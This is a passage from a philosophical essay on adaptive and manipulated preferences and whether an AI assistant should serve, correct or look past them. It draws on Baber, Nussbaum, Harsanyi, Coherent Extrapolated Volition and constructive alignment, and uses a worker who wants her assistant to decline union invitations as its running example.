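Baber thinks that preferences can really change but rarely do. Her example is the 1973 Stockholm bank robbery, in which hostages became attached to their captors. One of them, Kristin Ehnmark, telephoned the prime minister and begged him to let her leave with the robbers. She later said that in such a situation "all your values, the morals you have, change in some way". The hostages were not eager to be rescued, whereas the women Nussbaum describes took better options once they believed those options were real.

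The survey evidence is more ambiguous than Baber allows. In 19 countries, at least a third of women agreed that a husband may be justified in beating his wife, and in Rwanda 96% did. Baber suspects that many of them were reporting the local rules, since a woman who knows of no other rules may not distinguish between what is allowed and what is right. She points out that agreement later fell sharply in some places, such as Nigeria, where it went from 44% in 2003 to 21% in 2013. She also notes that education and household wealth were the most consistent predictors of disagreement. But the figures would look the same if many women had sincerely accepted the practice and then changed their minds.

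Baber's account is also hard to refute. When people take a better option, she concludes that they preferred it all along. When they hesitate, she suggests that they doubt it is really available. In a footnote she applies this to working-class Americans who call for jobs in coal mines. She thinks they are unlikely to prefer these to jobs in green energy and are simply sceptical about the alternative. She may be right, but a miner could also want the job because he likes mining. The Stockholm case indicates that her account would be challenged by someone who refuses an option while plainly believing it is available. For the worker in the company town, that option might be a union that has already won recognition at her plant and published its dues and pay rates. If she understands all this and still declines, it is hard to maintain that she secretly prefers to join.

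Even if Baber is right about all these women, her argument gives only limited support to serving preferences as people express them. By preferences she means informed preferences, and she says that people's choices often fail to reveal them. On Baber's account, the job-matching service that learned from Jayamma's kiln would get the women's preferences wrong. She defends the women's good sense. She wants to give poor people money, decent roads and reliable electricity, and let them use these as they choose, without trying to raise their consciousness.

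Nussbaum, in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Options*, replies in effect that a list of Vasanti's options and their consequences leaves out that she had no idea of her own rights. Nussbaum thinks a preference to put up with abuse should not have the same role in social policy as a preference to protect one's own body. Baber can agree about the policy, because she thinks Vasanti never preferred the abuse to a safe home. They still disagree about whether a woman in Vasanti's position needs to learn only that she has somewhere to go, or also that she is entitled to leave.

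The philosopher Serene Khader takes a position between them. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, she keeps the term "adaptive preference" but treats oppressed people as agents who make reasonable choices within limited options. She faults such a preference because it does not lead to a flourishing life. Her view avoids suggesting that the women cannot think for themselves, but somebody still has to decide what flourishing requires.

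In *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring* (2018), Dorsey argues that if the standard examples are troubling, the reason cannot be that the preferences are adaptive. He takes no stand on whether they are troubling. Someone who moves from the coast to the mountains and gives up sailing for skiing has also fitted her wants to her options, and nobody worries about her. If Jayamma's acceptance of her job is a problem, the explanation must be something else, such as how little the kiln pays. Bruckner's *In defense of adaptive preferences* goes further, arguing that many preferences other philosophers have dismissed as sour grapes are fully rational and worth pursuing.

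*The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* (2020) answers Dorsey by arguing that some adaptive preferences are problematic because they involve a specific error in reasoning. If that is right, an assistant that spotted the error could point it out, as it would a mistake in a tax return. Terlazzo (2018), in *Must Adaptive Preferences Be Prudentially Bad for Us?*, argues that the same adaptive preference can be good for a person from the standpoint of one time in her life and bad from that of another. The tenant who has stopped wanting a garden might be happy in her flat at fifty, though the prospect would have dismayed her at twenty. It would be odd for her assistant to keep sending her listings for houses she cannot afford because she would have wanted one when she was younger.

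Dorsey's argument is about preferences that people adapt to poor options, and it does not carry over to preferences that others have implanted. A newspaper that lies to its readers wrongs them even if they end up wanting something harmless. The worker's poor options are therefore not enough to make her preference suspect, but evidence that someone deceived her might be.

### Who has the last word

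The economist John Harsanyi held that, in deciding what is good or bad for someone, "the ultimate criterion can only be his own wants and his own preferences". He called this the principle of preference autonomy in *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour* (1977).

Harsanyi argues for this standard partly by rejecting the alternatives. He says the standard cannot be pleasure, because people want things other than their own feelings. Someone who gives a friend a present, for example, mainly wants to please the friend. He also rejects a philosopher's list of worthwhile states of mind, such as the enjoyment of art. People want other things as well, and he cannot see how anyone could prove that they ought to want only what is on the list.

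Harsanyi then builds his account of the social good entirely out of individual preferences. If Uᵢ measures how well a social arrangement satisfies person i's preferences, and there are n people, the welfare of the society is the average:

W = (U₁ + U₂ + … + Uₙ) / n

Russell describes something similar when he defends AI alignment against the charge that it imposes one culture's values on everyone. He told Gardels that a simple AI that maximised the sum of everyone's utilities would automatically preserve cultural differences. Its actions would reflect the supposed communitarian values of Chinese people when only they were affected, and the supposed individualism of Americans when only Americans were.

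One objection is that the formula ignores how people came by their preferences. If the company spends twenty years persuading workers not to want a union, a town without one will score higher than before. Harsanyi saw a similar problem in other people's theories. He complains that most people raised in slave-holding or caste societies claimed a clear intuition that the local practices were just, and he refuses to trust intuitions that depend so heavily on upbringing. But preferences depend on upbringing too. He deals with mistaken preferences by counting only what a person would want with full information and careful reasoning, so the worker's actual request is not his ultimate criterion.

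Preference autonomy is a principle about what makes something good for a person, and it does not settle who may decide. An official could accept it, conclude that the worker's informed preference was to join, and sign her up. To rule this out, the anti-paternalist needs a further principle, that the worker has the right to decide about her own membership even when she is mistaken. Similarly, a surgeon who is quite sure that an operation would serve a patient's own goals must still ask for the patient's consent.

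Harsanyi does give a practical reason for deferring to the worker. People judge how much others would gain from something by imagining themselves in the others' place, and he warns that someone who hates seafood may do this badly for a person who loves fish. An organiser who enjoys long meetings could make the same mistake about a worker who left her last plant partly to avoid them.

The medical comparison also helps with preferences based on deception. If a patient refuses an operation because she has read a false story about it, her doctor should tell her the truth, and then accept her refusal if she still refuses. But the doctor needs some reason to think that this particular patient believes the story. Knowing only that she comes from a town with a bad newspaper is a much weaker reason to raise the subject.

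### The worker's invitations

On this view, the assistant keeps declining the invitations until she tells it to stop. It does not first tell her who owns the newspaper. If it has good evidence that she holds a particular false belief, for instance because she has told it that dues would cost her a day's pay a week, it can give her the correct figure once and then do as she asked.

Holders of this view think an assistant insults the worker if it does more than follow her instructions, and they have a fair point about who gets questioned. If the plant manager told his assistant to decline every message from the union, few people would want it to ask whether business school had shaped his opinions. Yet on Abercrombie, Hill and Turner's account, he is more likely than the worker to have absorbed the company's ideas. Questioning only the worker implies that her surroundings produced her views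 but that his are his own. Baber calls talk of poor women's adaptive preferences "patronizing and insulting" because it suggests that deprivation has damaged them psychologically. The worker who tried a union, disliked it and moved away would have particular reason to be annoyed, since she would have to justify her decision to software that has worse evidence than she had.

An assistant that takes her at her word still has some work to do. She may be typing on a work phone, so Scott's argument suggests telling her that her employer might be able to read the conversation, then letting her repeat or change the instruction somewhere safer. Baber's argument suggests asking her, when the filter is set up, whether she would like to be told if circumstances change, for example if the union wins recognition at her plant. A good assistant would ask much the same thing about messages from recruiters,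 and in either case would leave her alone if she said no.

The rules must also be the same whatever the subject. An assistant that questions a request to block the union should also question a request to block the management newsletter. When the worker in the union's town wants to delete everything from the anti-union group, the assistant gives her the same warning about who can read her messages, asks the same single question, and then does as she asked.

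This policy will sometimes fail people. A worker who has believed the newspaper all her life may decline any further news, and the assistant will then help her to go on believing it. Most holders of this view would accept that, as they accept other mistakes people make with their own lives. It is harder to accept here because union membership also affects other workers. If several hundred workers each block the union for the same false reason, the minority who want one may never get it. Preference autonomy covers only what is good for the person who holds the preference. The best reply is that every vote also affects other people, and officials count ballots without asking where voters got their opinions. Someone who wants an assistant to scrutinize an instruction about email more closely has to explain why it deserves more suspicion than a vote.

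## The view that AI should correct manipulated preferences before serving them

On a third view, an assistant should work out how manipulation changed a person's preference, undo the damage as far as possible, and then serve the preference that remains. It would treat some instructions like a contract, which a court can set aside if one party signed because the other lied, rather than like a ballot, which counts however the voter formed her opinion.

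This view is attractive because the worker in the company town remains the authority on her own life. The assistant serves her preferences, not an expert's list of what is good for people, and the owner of the newspaper does not get his way merely because he reached her first. But almost every want has causes outside the person who has it, so the assistant needs a test for which wants to correct. The main candidates are based on what she would want if she knew more, whether she approves of the want, how she acquired it, what methods someone used to cause it, and who gains from it. Each test fails in some cases, though they don't all fail in the same ones.

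### What she would want if she knew more

Under the information test, a preference counts if the person would still have it when well informed and reasoning well. Harsanyi sets this standard and also requires that the person be in a good state of mind for choosing. He first called such preferences "true", to distinguish them from the "manifest" preferences shown in a person's behaviour, and later renamed them "informed preferences".

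In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, Harsanyi gives the example of Ron, who has pneumonia and asks for medicine B because he wrongly believes it works better than medicine A. B would do almost nothing for him. A doctor who gives him B does what he asked but defeats his purpose in asking. A worker who avoids the union because of a false story about dues is in much the same position.

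Sometimes people can be given the missing information to see whether their preferences change. Kanwal and Tran report from their earlier research that some students' preferences about their education rested on mistaken folk theories, and that correcting the theories changed the preferences. When this test isn't possible, Harsanyi suggests two kinds of evidence. One is the person's other preferences. For example, a patient who wants to recover would presumably want the drug that works. The other is what knowledgeable people prefer. If most people with experience of something value it highly, a person with no interest in it probably would too if she knew more, unless something prevents her from enjoying it. This second kind of evidence could mislead in the company town, because the people who know most about belonging to a union are its current members, and those who hated it have left.

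The test also needs a limit on what counts as information. The philosopher James Griffin imagined someone who dislikes caviar but would love it after training his palate. Harsanyi says that, for now, this person has an informed preference only for eating caviar with a trained palate. A worker who would love union meetings after ten years as a shop steward is not misinformed if she finds them dull today, because telling her facts would not turn her into the different sort of person who would love them.

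The best counterexample comes from conditioning. Harsanyi says people acquire many of their drives through largely unconscious learning, which can spread to things that resemble the original cause. For example, someone may resent a stranger because his accent is like a bad teacher's. Suppose the company's newspaper printed union badges beside its crime reports for twenty years. A reader might still feel uneasy on seeing a badge after learning every relevant fact. Harsanyi could answer that she is not in a good state of mind for choosing, but then someone has to judge which of her feelings are distortions, and more information will not settle that.

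The philosopher Richard Brandt proposed a procedure for such cases, which he called cognitive psychotherapy. The person repeatedly pictures, as vividly as she can, what would follow from satisfying the desire and from leaving it unsatisfied. If the desire survives, Brandt counts it as rational. Harsanyi objects that a drug addict's craving might survive even though the addict had concluded that he would be much better off without it. He thinks the addict's considered judgment should decide the matter, not a psychological exercise whose outcome the addict does not control.

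### Whether she approves of wanting it

Under the endorsement test, a desire counts as a person's own if she approves of having it. The test assumes that people have preferences about their own motives, an idea for which Kanwal and Tran cite a 1971 paper by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. It works well for the addict, and for the neurotic in one of Harsanyi's examples who washes his hands very often, to some extent voluntarily, but against his real wishes. A shopping service that learned from this man's behaviour would send him more soap, even though he might say, if asked, that he wanted to stop.

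The test of whether people approve of their own desires can fail because whoever implants a desire can also implant the approval. A company newspaper that taught workers to dislike unions could also teach them to admire self-reliance. A worker who then examined her dislike of unions would approve of it because of what the newspaper had taught her.

The test can also favour the manipulator. A boy who grows up in a church that condemns homosexuality may be attracted to men and wish he were not. If his approval decides which desires are his, the attraction counts as an intrusion and the church's disapproval counts as part of his real self. An assistant that applied the test would follow the judgment the church implanted and help him suppress a desire that nobody gave him.

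### How she came to want it

Under the history test, a want counts unless the person would reject it on learning how it arose. The test can use facts the person didn't know when approving of the want. For example, a man proud of his patriotism might feel differently about it if he learned that a ministry had invented the folk tales of his childhood to prepare boys for war.

In a 1982 essay on how wants arise, Elster gives a partial test for what kind of process changed a want. He uses Sen's example of a farm labourer who is reluctant to move to the city but might come to prefer it if he did. The labourer might have learned more about city life, or he might just have got used to it. If he still prefers the city after being sent back to the farm, he probably learned something. If his old preference returns, he was probably just adjusting to wherever he lived.

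The worker might similarly spend two years at a unionised plant in another state and come home in favour of unions. If her new opinion faded within a few months, this would suggest that she tends to adopt the views of the people around her, and perhaps that she had acquired her old dislike of unions in the same way. It would not be proof, since she might still hold the new opinion but be afraid to express it at home. Elster warns that an irreversible change need not come from learning, because addiction can be irreversible too. He also does not recommend that everybody try everything, because people who spent every second year of their childhood in the countryside would make better-informed choices about where to live but would have "less character".

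The history test fails when the manipulation has also shaped how the person reacts to learning about it. Suppose a woman raised in a sect learns that her parents burned every outside book before she could read it. She may be grateful that they protected her. Her wish to stay then passes the test, even though her parents worked hard to control what she would want.

### What the influencer did and who gained

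Under the means test, a preference is suspect if someone caused it by hiding what they were doing or by getting around the judgment of the person who holds it. The energy-drink firm that secretly pays a popular pupil clearly fails this test. A practical advantage is that investigators can look for contracts and memos instead of guessing what her classmates would think under ideal conditions.

But parents and teachers also form children's wants without consent, and often without giving reasons, as when they teach a two-year-old to share her toys. Kanwal and Tran trace such moral education back to Aristotle, who thought it should shape desire through habit. A defender of the test could make an exception for habits that the child can examine when she grows up. That exception would also cover the pupils in the company town if they could later get other newspapers, even though few of them ever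 looked.

The means test also can't show what the pupils would have wanted to drink if the drinks firm hadn't influenced them. It can show that the firm wronged them, but some might have liked its drinks anyway.

The beneficiary test treats a preference as suspect if the influencer gains at the person's expense. This fits a casino that trains its customers to chase their losses, and an outsider can often apply the test by checking who profits. An honest baker also gains when the smell of bread draws people in, and they leave with less money. The bread was plausibly worth more to them than its price, but establishing this requires knowing what is good for them or what they really prefer, which the test was supposed to help determine.

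The beneficiary test also misses selfless manipulators. A volunteer who terrifies teenagers with invented stories about drugs may earn nothing and sincerely want to help them, but he has still interfered with their ability to judge for themselves.

### Four workers with the same instruction

Imagine four workers in the company town who all ask their assistants to turn down every union invitation. The plant pays less than unionised plants do, and the company keeps the difference.

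- **Marta** believes the company newspaper's inflated figure for union dues. She is proud of not needing a union. She would join if she knew the real cost, and would reject her old opinion on learning that the paper had lied.
- **June** grew up on the same newspaper, which ran frequent stories about corrupt unions and never mentioned a strike that won a pay rise. She has since read the full record and accepts it, but unions still repel her. She likes this about herself, and when a friend explains how the owner chose the stories, she shrugs.
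- **Ellen** wanted a union until three drives failed because the organisers ran out of money. She knows what unions do but no longer cares. She wishes she still had some fight in her, and she rejects her indifference when she thinks about how it came about.
- **Pat** heard the manager and a union organiser debate in public, both with accurate figures. She decided that she would rather negotiate for herself, although she knew she would earn less.

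| Test | Marta | June | Ellen | Pat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Correct | Serve | Serve | Serve |
| Endorsement | Serve | Serve | Correct | Serve |
| History | Correct | Serve | Correct | Serve |
| Means | Correct | Correct | Serve | Serve |
| Beneficiary | Correct | Correct | Serve | Correct, if only pay matters |

No two tests give the same results for all four women. Marta's case is the easiest, because her preference fails four of the tests and the correction is a single number. Ellen would benefit from a conversation about whether she wants to hear about any new drive. Pat's preference fails only the beneficiary test, and only on the assumption that she should care more about money than she does.

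June is the hard case for this view because her dislike of unions is fully an implanted preference, yet the assistant has nothing to tell her. It could try to change her feelings by showing her a year of warm stories about unions, but that would be the newspaper's own method. The assistant can know that someone implanted her preference without knowing what the corrected one would be.

The verdicts are the same if the union is the dominant party. If its newspaper had invented a wage cut at a non-union plant and a worker believed the story, her assistant should tell her the truth before deleting everything from the anti-union group.

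Harsanyi's view would limit what an assistant may do when it thinks a preference needs correcting. He would allow force only to prevent utterly intolerable damage to the person or serious damage to innocent bystanders, but he thinks people are generally free to refuse help with something they consider harmful to the person who wants it. For example, a person has no duty to buy an alcoholic another drink, but also no right to stop him drinking by force. By analogy, the assistant could refuse to filter the invitations but could not sign the worker up. The analogy is a little too favorable to the assistant, since the alcoholic can go to another bar. If every phone in town ran the same assistant, its refusal would matter much more than one person's refusal to buy a drink.

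### Who does the correcting

Any correction has to rely on someone's judgment, most obviously the person's own or someone else's. Harsanyi points out that nobody has direct access to correct information. An observer has to estimate the worker's informed preferences from the best information he has, so two observers with different information may disagree about them. If she works them out herself, she uses the same beliefs that produced her actual preferences and will conclude that the two coincide, so Marta, left to herself, would find nothing to correct.

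An assistant could give her a month of reading and debate, but she would start with ideas she got from the newspaper about which sources to trust and which arguments to take seriously. Someone could try to correct those ideas first, but whether she accepted the correction would depend on still earlier habits of judgment, also learned in the company town. This regress has no natural end, because a person with no upbringing would have no preferences to consult.

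Someone must also decide what goes on the reading list, how long the process lasts and when to stop correcting preferences. *Utility, informed preference, or happiness* argues that Harsanyi stopped too soon, because his reasons for replacing actual preferences with informed ones, taken to their logical conclusion, would force him to replace informed preferences with happiness.

Harsanyi also chooses to exclude some true preferences from his measure of the social good: those that come from sadism, envy, resentment or malice. He argues that morality rests on goodwill towards others, and that goodwill towards one person cannot oblige anyone to help that person hurt another. Few people would want an assistant to help a sadist, but resentment is more difficult. A worker may want a union mainly because she resents a manager whose bonus is larger than her yearly wage. In the company town, the manager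 and the union organiser would probably disagree about whether her motive is spite or a sense of injustice, and so about whether her preference should count. The German philosopher Leonard Nelson had proposed respecting only "legitimate" interests, but Harsanyi says that Nelson offered no clear criterion for them, and leaves the problem for another occasion.

Because of the regress, no correction is neutral, but some corrections depend much less than others on who makes them. Marta can check a correction about union dues by standards she already accepts, by looking at a member's payslip. Her upbringing may make her reluctant to look, but it does not stop her from reading the number. To correct June's feelings, however, someone would first have to decide what June ought to feel.

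### Coherent extrapolated volition

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) is the best-known proposal for an AI that corrects preferences. Yudkowsky wrote it for a future superintelligence that could reshape the world, but he starts with a small example. Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. In Yudkowsky's terms, Fred's decision is for box A and his volition is for box B.

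For harder questions, the AI would predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish to be, and had developed further together. It would do this for all of humanity and act where the resulting wishes agreed. Yudkowsky defines several quantities that affect how far anyone should trust the prediction:

- **Distance** is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as she is now. At a short distance she would readily agree, and at a long one she would find the wish incomprehensible.
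- **Spread** is how unpredictable the extrapolated wish is.
- **Muddle** is how far it contradicts itself, as with someone who would complain whether or not he got a banana.

Agreement depends on how strong and clear a preference is, as well as how many people share it. A weak, muddled preference of 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear one of 10%. The AI would also need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Yudkowsky changed his mind almost at once about where these rules belonged. He decided they might suit the world people eventually chose, but building them into the starting procedure could make it too hard to change.

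He acknowledges the regress, since the programmers have to choose a starting procedure and "The decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision." He answers that the first procedure only needs to be satisfactory, because people's extrapolated wishes can then rewrite it. He admits that different satisfactory starts might lead to different final procedures, each the best by its own standard, but he does not much mind as long as the result is a good place to live. That is less reassuring to anyone worried about powerful actors, who would have a strong interest in choosing the starting procedure.

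Yudkowsky considers having a "Last Judge" look at the predicted outcome before the AI acts, and answer only yes or no. But he notes that many Americans of 1800 would have been horrified by the America of 2000, and that even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. A judge from the present would have present-day prejudices, so the final check would also depend on a mind that had already been shaped.

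The proposal includes some protection against manipulation, since its model of people developing together could leave out social influences they would not want included. But if propaganda had reached nearly everyone and the extrapolation failed to undo it, the result would look like genuine agreement. If a government had instead kept its public evenly divided, as the elite in Kunievsky's model often prefers to do, failing to undo the division would leave no agreement, and the AI would do nothing about the matter. LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* lists two main problems with the proposal, the great difficulty of carrying it out and the possibility that human values do not converge.

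Yudkowsky recommends that ordinary helpers do much less. A friend should not go beyond the point where Fred would readily agree, because people are bad at extrapolating one another's wishes and too eager to interfere in one another's lives. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it". He does not extend this rule to a genie that could grant a catastrophic wish. An assistant that manages email is much closer to the friend than to the genie, so by this rule it should tell Marta the true cost of dues and then do as she says.

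### Governing the path of a person's preferences

Kanwal and Tran presented their proposal, constructive alignment, at a workshop in Singapore in January 2026. They argue that AI systems inevitably change what people want, so developers should govern how those wants develop, not just satisfy the ones people have today. They build on a model by Carroll and colleagues in which an AI's actions can change a person's later evaluations.

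At each time t, the model has five parts: the state of the world x, the person's preferences θ, her beliefs b, the AI's action a, and the way the system presents things to her, m. The preferences have layers, which run from immediate wants through practical goals and long-term commitments to abstract values. Together, these parts determine the probabilities of what comes next:

(xₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁, bₜ₊₁) ~ P( · | xₜ, θₜ, bₜ, aₜ, mₜ)

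Kanwal and Tran separate a from m because the AI chooses its actions, while designers and institutions choose the presentation. An email assistant's decision to decline an invitation belongs to a, and whether the screen shows declined invitations at all belongs to m. The system tries to increase the person's true well-being along the whole path, which it can only estimate, while meeting these conditions:

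1. **Inner coherence.** The layers of her preferences should not conflict too much, as they do when someone works longer hours to support her family and the work damages her family life. If D measures the conflict at each moment and γ discounts later conflict, then Σ γᵗDₜ must not exceed a set tolerance.
2. **Reflective endorsement.** At the final time T, she should not be too dissatisfied with the path when she judges it by the preferences she then has, θ_T.
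3. **Bounded influence.** Her expected preferences under the AI's policy π should stay close to what they would have been under a baseline policy π₀. The gap at time t is Δₜ = d(E_π[θₜ], E_π₀[θₜ]), where d is a measure of distance. Each gap must stay below a limit δ, and their sum below a budget B.
4. **Epistemic integrity.** Her factual errors about matters that affect her preferences should not be expected to grow from one moment to the next. The condition does not apply to moral disagreements.

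Under a fifth aim, empowerment, the system should keep more of her options open the less certain it is about what she wants. This aim has no formula of its own.

These conditions share several of the earlier problems. A worker whose wants, goals, commitments and values all came from the company's newspaper would have very little inner conflict. Reflective endorsement depends on the preferences she ends up with, so after a successful manipulation she will approve of what happened. None of the conditions depends on who gains.

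Bounded influence therefore has to provide most of the protection against manipulation, and its result depends on the baseline. Suppose Marta's wish to join the union is 2 on a scale from 0 to 10 and would stay there without an assistant. Her assistant tells her the true cost of dues, and her wish rises to 5 and stays there. The gap adds 3 to the total every week, so the assistant exceeds a budget of 25 in the ninth week because it told her the truth once. An assistant that hid all the invitations and left her at 2 would use none of the budget.

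Now suppose the baseline is a town with an independent newspaper, where her wish would have been 5 all along. The assistant that told her the truth uses none of the budget, and the one that hid the invitations exceeds it in the ninth week. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that a baseline of no intervention works for limiting manipulation by the AI but is insufficient where a person's existing preferences encode structural harm, such as discrimination or addiction. They leave the choice of baseline open.

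The epistemic integrity condition instead compares Marta's beliefs with what she believed a moment earlier. If the newspaper prints a new lie tomorrow and she believes it, her error grows and the condition fails, even if the assistant played no part. Read literally, the formula would require the assistant to counteract the newspaper, which goes well beyond Kanwal and Tran's stated minimum that a system should not make such errors worse.

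### Whether anyone could measure the conditions

Factual errors are the easiest to measure, because researchers can ask workers what union dues cost and compare the answers with the real figure. For beliefs about the future, Kanwal and Tran suggest scoring rules that reward accurate probabilities. The belief that a union would be good for the town is much harder to score. Researchers would also learn little from quizzing June, who has her facts right.

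Researchers can also measure influence by giving an AI system to a random subset of people and comparing them with the rest. Kanwal and Tran cite a randomised study, run before the 2018 US election, in which removing people's access to Facebook reduced political polarisation and raised their reported well-being. Such a study gives a baseline for a group but not for any one person, who cannot both have and lack the system. It also has to run for as long as the effect takes to develop, so it would be a slow way to study influence that builds up over twenty years.

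Bounded influence compares expected preferences, so it also misses changes that cancel out in the average. If an assistant turned half of a group of undecided workers into fierce supporters of the union and the other half into fierce opponents, the average would not move and the formula would record no influence. Comparing the whole spread of opinions in each group would fix this, but Kanwal and Tran's formula does not do so.

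Inner coherence and reflective endorsement are harder still, because the questions researchers ask can change the answers. Kanwal and Tran cite evidence that people favour a medical treatment more when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, even when the probabilities are identical. People's preferences also depend on whether they choose between options, rate them or put a price on them. A conflict between two layers of a worker's preferences might therefore exist only because the researcher asked about each one differently. Endorsement also depends on when the worker is asked. After three months of tedious meetings she may regret joining the union, and after ten years she may be glad she did.

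Even with good measurements, someone would have to set the tolerances and the budget. Kanwal and Tran present their model as a starting point and say that these choices involve moral commitments as well as facts. Researchers could most easily check the condition about factual error. An assistant that applied only that condition would correct Marta's figure and do what June asked, which is almost what people who favour serving preferences as expressed already recommend. To treat June differently, the developers would have to decide which newspaper she should have grown up with.

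## The view that AI should aim at interests or agreed norms instead

An assistant that tried to change June's dislike of unions would have no false belief to correct. Some philosophers and AI researchers think an assistant should not aim to satisfy preferences at all. Some of them would have it aim at what is good for the person, and others would have it follow rules for its job, agreed on by the people the job affects. Both groups would still have it pay close attention to what people want, but as evidence.

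The obvious objection is that someone has to write the list of what is good for people or run the talks that produce the rules. In the company town, the company may well do this, and the workers who join the talks will bring opinions they got from its newspaper.

### Opportunities instead of wants

Nussbaum used her list of central capabilities to tell harmful from harmless adaptation, but the list could also serve as a target for AI. A capability is a real opportunity to do or be something. Someone who fasts for religious reasons has the capability to be well fed and chooses not to use it, while a starving person lacks it.

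Suppose a worker earns $20 an hour and wants $30. A system that measures the share of what she wants that she gets will score her at two-thirds. Her newspaper then reports for years that nobody in her trade earns more than $20, and she comes to want $20. Her score rises to 100%, although her pay has not changed. Someone using a capability standard would check whether she could afford a dentist, and would get the same answer before and after her wants changed.

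Researchers have begun to apply this idea to AI. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) cites a formal account of AI assistance by London and Heidari, who define well-being in terms of capabilities rather than preferences. They can therefore distinguish trivial help, which would presumably include tidying the worker's inbox, from help that advances a person's plans for her life, such as finding the worker an evening course in electrical work.

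Under a capability standard, the assistant also doesn't need to find out where a preference came from. The test is whether the worker could join a union if she wanted to. If the company sacks organisers, she lacks that opportunity whatever happens to her email. If joining is safe, the assistant can decline the invitations, as long as it keeps them where she can find them and she knows how to undo the filter. It would do the same for Pat, who heard both sides debate and whose preference nobody implanted.

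### Gabriel's case for well-being

Gabriel considers six possible targets for AI, including well-being, by which he means goods such as health, security, education, autonomy, relationships and a sense of self-worth. People disagree about what well-being consists of, but he thinks they disagree much less about its core than about which goals are rational. An AI that served people's interests would not help them harm themselves, and would be less likely to harm others. He therefore treats "do not act against human interests" as a rough limit on acceptable AI, alongside safety.

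He does not think aiming at interests is enough. Stealing might be in someone's interest, but that does not entitle him to steal, and it would be wrong for a society to punish an innocent person even if this would prevent a riot. A theory of well-being also leaves open how to weigh one person's interests against another's, whether animals and future people count, and whether the natural world matters for its own sake. In the company town, a union might raise the worker's pay but cause a younger colleague to lose his job. The assistant could know exactly how good or bad this was for each of them and still have no rule for choosing between them.

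Autonomy causes a similar difficulty for a single person. It is on Gabriel's list of goods, so an assistant that ignored the worker's instruction in order to protect her income would harm her in one respect to help her in another.

A company would struggle to skew the core of such a list in its favor, because few people would believe a report that hunger is good for them. But the core does not settle whether a worker is better off in a union. The company could add "harmony at work" to the list, the union could add "solidarity", and each could find sincere people to defend its entry.

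Khader's answer is to question adaptive preferences by deliberating with the people who hold them. An aid worker who suspected that Jayamma had merely got used to the brick kiln would talk to her before drawing any conclusion. Jayamma might explain that the better-paid shift starts before her children leave for school, which the aid worker could not have learned from any list.

Deliberation still leaves the aid worker with more power than Jayamma. The aid worker chooses which preferences to question and may control the money. Jayamma's view of what she can reasonably expect comes from the life she has led. But she can correct the aid worker's mistakes and ask her own questions, which she cannot do with a finished list. An assistant could hold a similar conversation with June, but its developer would already have decided that her opinion of unions was worth raising.

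### Four assumptions about preferences

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that most alignment research relies on some combination of four ideas, all of which they reject:

1. People behave roughly as if they were maximising the satisfaction of their preferences.
2. A rational agent maximises expected utility, meaning the value of each possible outcome weighted by its probability, and AI systems should meet this standard.
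3. An AI aligned with one person should satisfy that person's preferences as fully as possible.
4. An AI aligned with many people should satisfy their combined preferences.

AI researchers usually put the first idea into a formula known as Boltzmann rationality. The probability that a person picks option c is

P(c) ∝ exp(β E[U(c)])

where E[U(c)] is the utility she can expect from c, and β is how reliably she picks the better option. If β is zero she chooses at random, and as β grows she almost always chooses the best. Suppose the worker declines nine invitations out of ten. Declining is then nine times as likely as accepting, and the formula implies a gap in utility of ln 9 / β, or about 2.2 if β is 1. The formula allows for random slips. But a slanted newspaper pushes her choices in one direction, and a system using the formula would count the whole push as preference.

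Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that people make systematic mistakes and construct their preferences from reasons and values, so a record of choices leaves out why someone chose. They also criticize expected utility theory, partly because a rational person may find two careers impossible to compare, and partly because the theory does not address which preferences are acceptable. June could pursue her implanted aims with perfect consistency and fully meet the theory's standard of rationality.

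Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' case against serving one person's preferences resembles the worry about powerful actors who shape what people want. They accept that an AI could sometimes serve what a person would want if she knew more. But preferences also adapt to oppressive or addictive surroundings, and the new preferences are then no better informed than the old ones. Many social norms also shape preferences in ways that seem contrary to a person's interests. In these cases an AI could serve any of several sets of preferences, and they think it needs a further standard to choose among them.

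They have practical objections to combining everyone's preferences. If most of the people who rate a chatbot's answers do not notice a certain kind of insult, a system trained on the average rating will not detect it either. Calculating what would best satisfy all of humanity is far beyond any computer. They also expect the attempt to end in "a tyranny of creator values", because no developer able to build such a powerful system has an incentive to make it impartial.

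Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also think that developers misdescribe their own methods. The people who rate a chatbot's answers seldom report what they would like for themselves. The developer asks them how helpful, harmless or truthful an answer is, and a rater can judge an answer helpful without wanting to read it. So in practice, human-feedback training already teaches a model to meet standards for its job. The researchers would like developers to choose those standards openly.

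### A good assistant

For a general-purpose assistant, they suggest starting from the ideal of a good human assistant. Such an assistant doesn't overstate what it knows about a person's wishes. When a choice is hard, it helps the person make an informed decision without pretending to know which option is better. It respects the values behind the person's requests, which can take priority over the requests themselves, and it lets those values change without manipulating or restricting them. It also respects other people, so it might try to talk the person out of acting in anger, and might refuse to help them harm someone.

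Such an assistant would decline the worker's invitations. But suppose the union wrote to warn her about a faulty guard on the press she operates. Although she asked to hear nothing from the union, she obviously cares about avoiding injury, so the assistant should show her the warning. Most cases would be less clear. An email about a pay rise at the next plant might concern something she values or be what she was trying to avoid, and the assistant would do better to ask her than to guess.

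Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want the people affected by each kind of AI system to negotiate its standards, rather than have developers settle them alone. Self-driving cars and email assistants, for example, would follow different standards. The parties would only have to agree on how the system should behave, not on everything that matters in life.

A negotiation can be fair in a weaker or a stronger sense. The weaker sense requires everyone to gain compared with a fair starting position. In the company town, hardly anyone hears from the union if talks fail, which suits the company. If the present situation is the starting position, any rule that lets more invitations through makes the company worse off, so the company can refuse it. To prevent this, someone has to specify a fairer starting position, and the company will want a say in that too.

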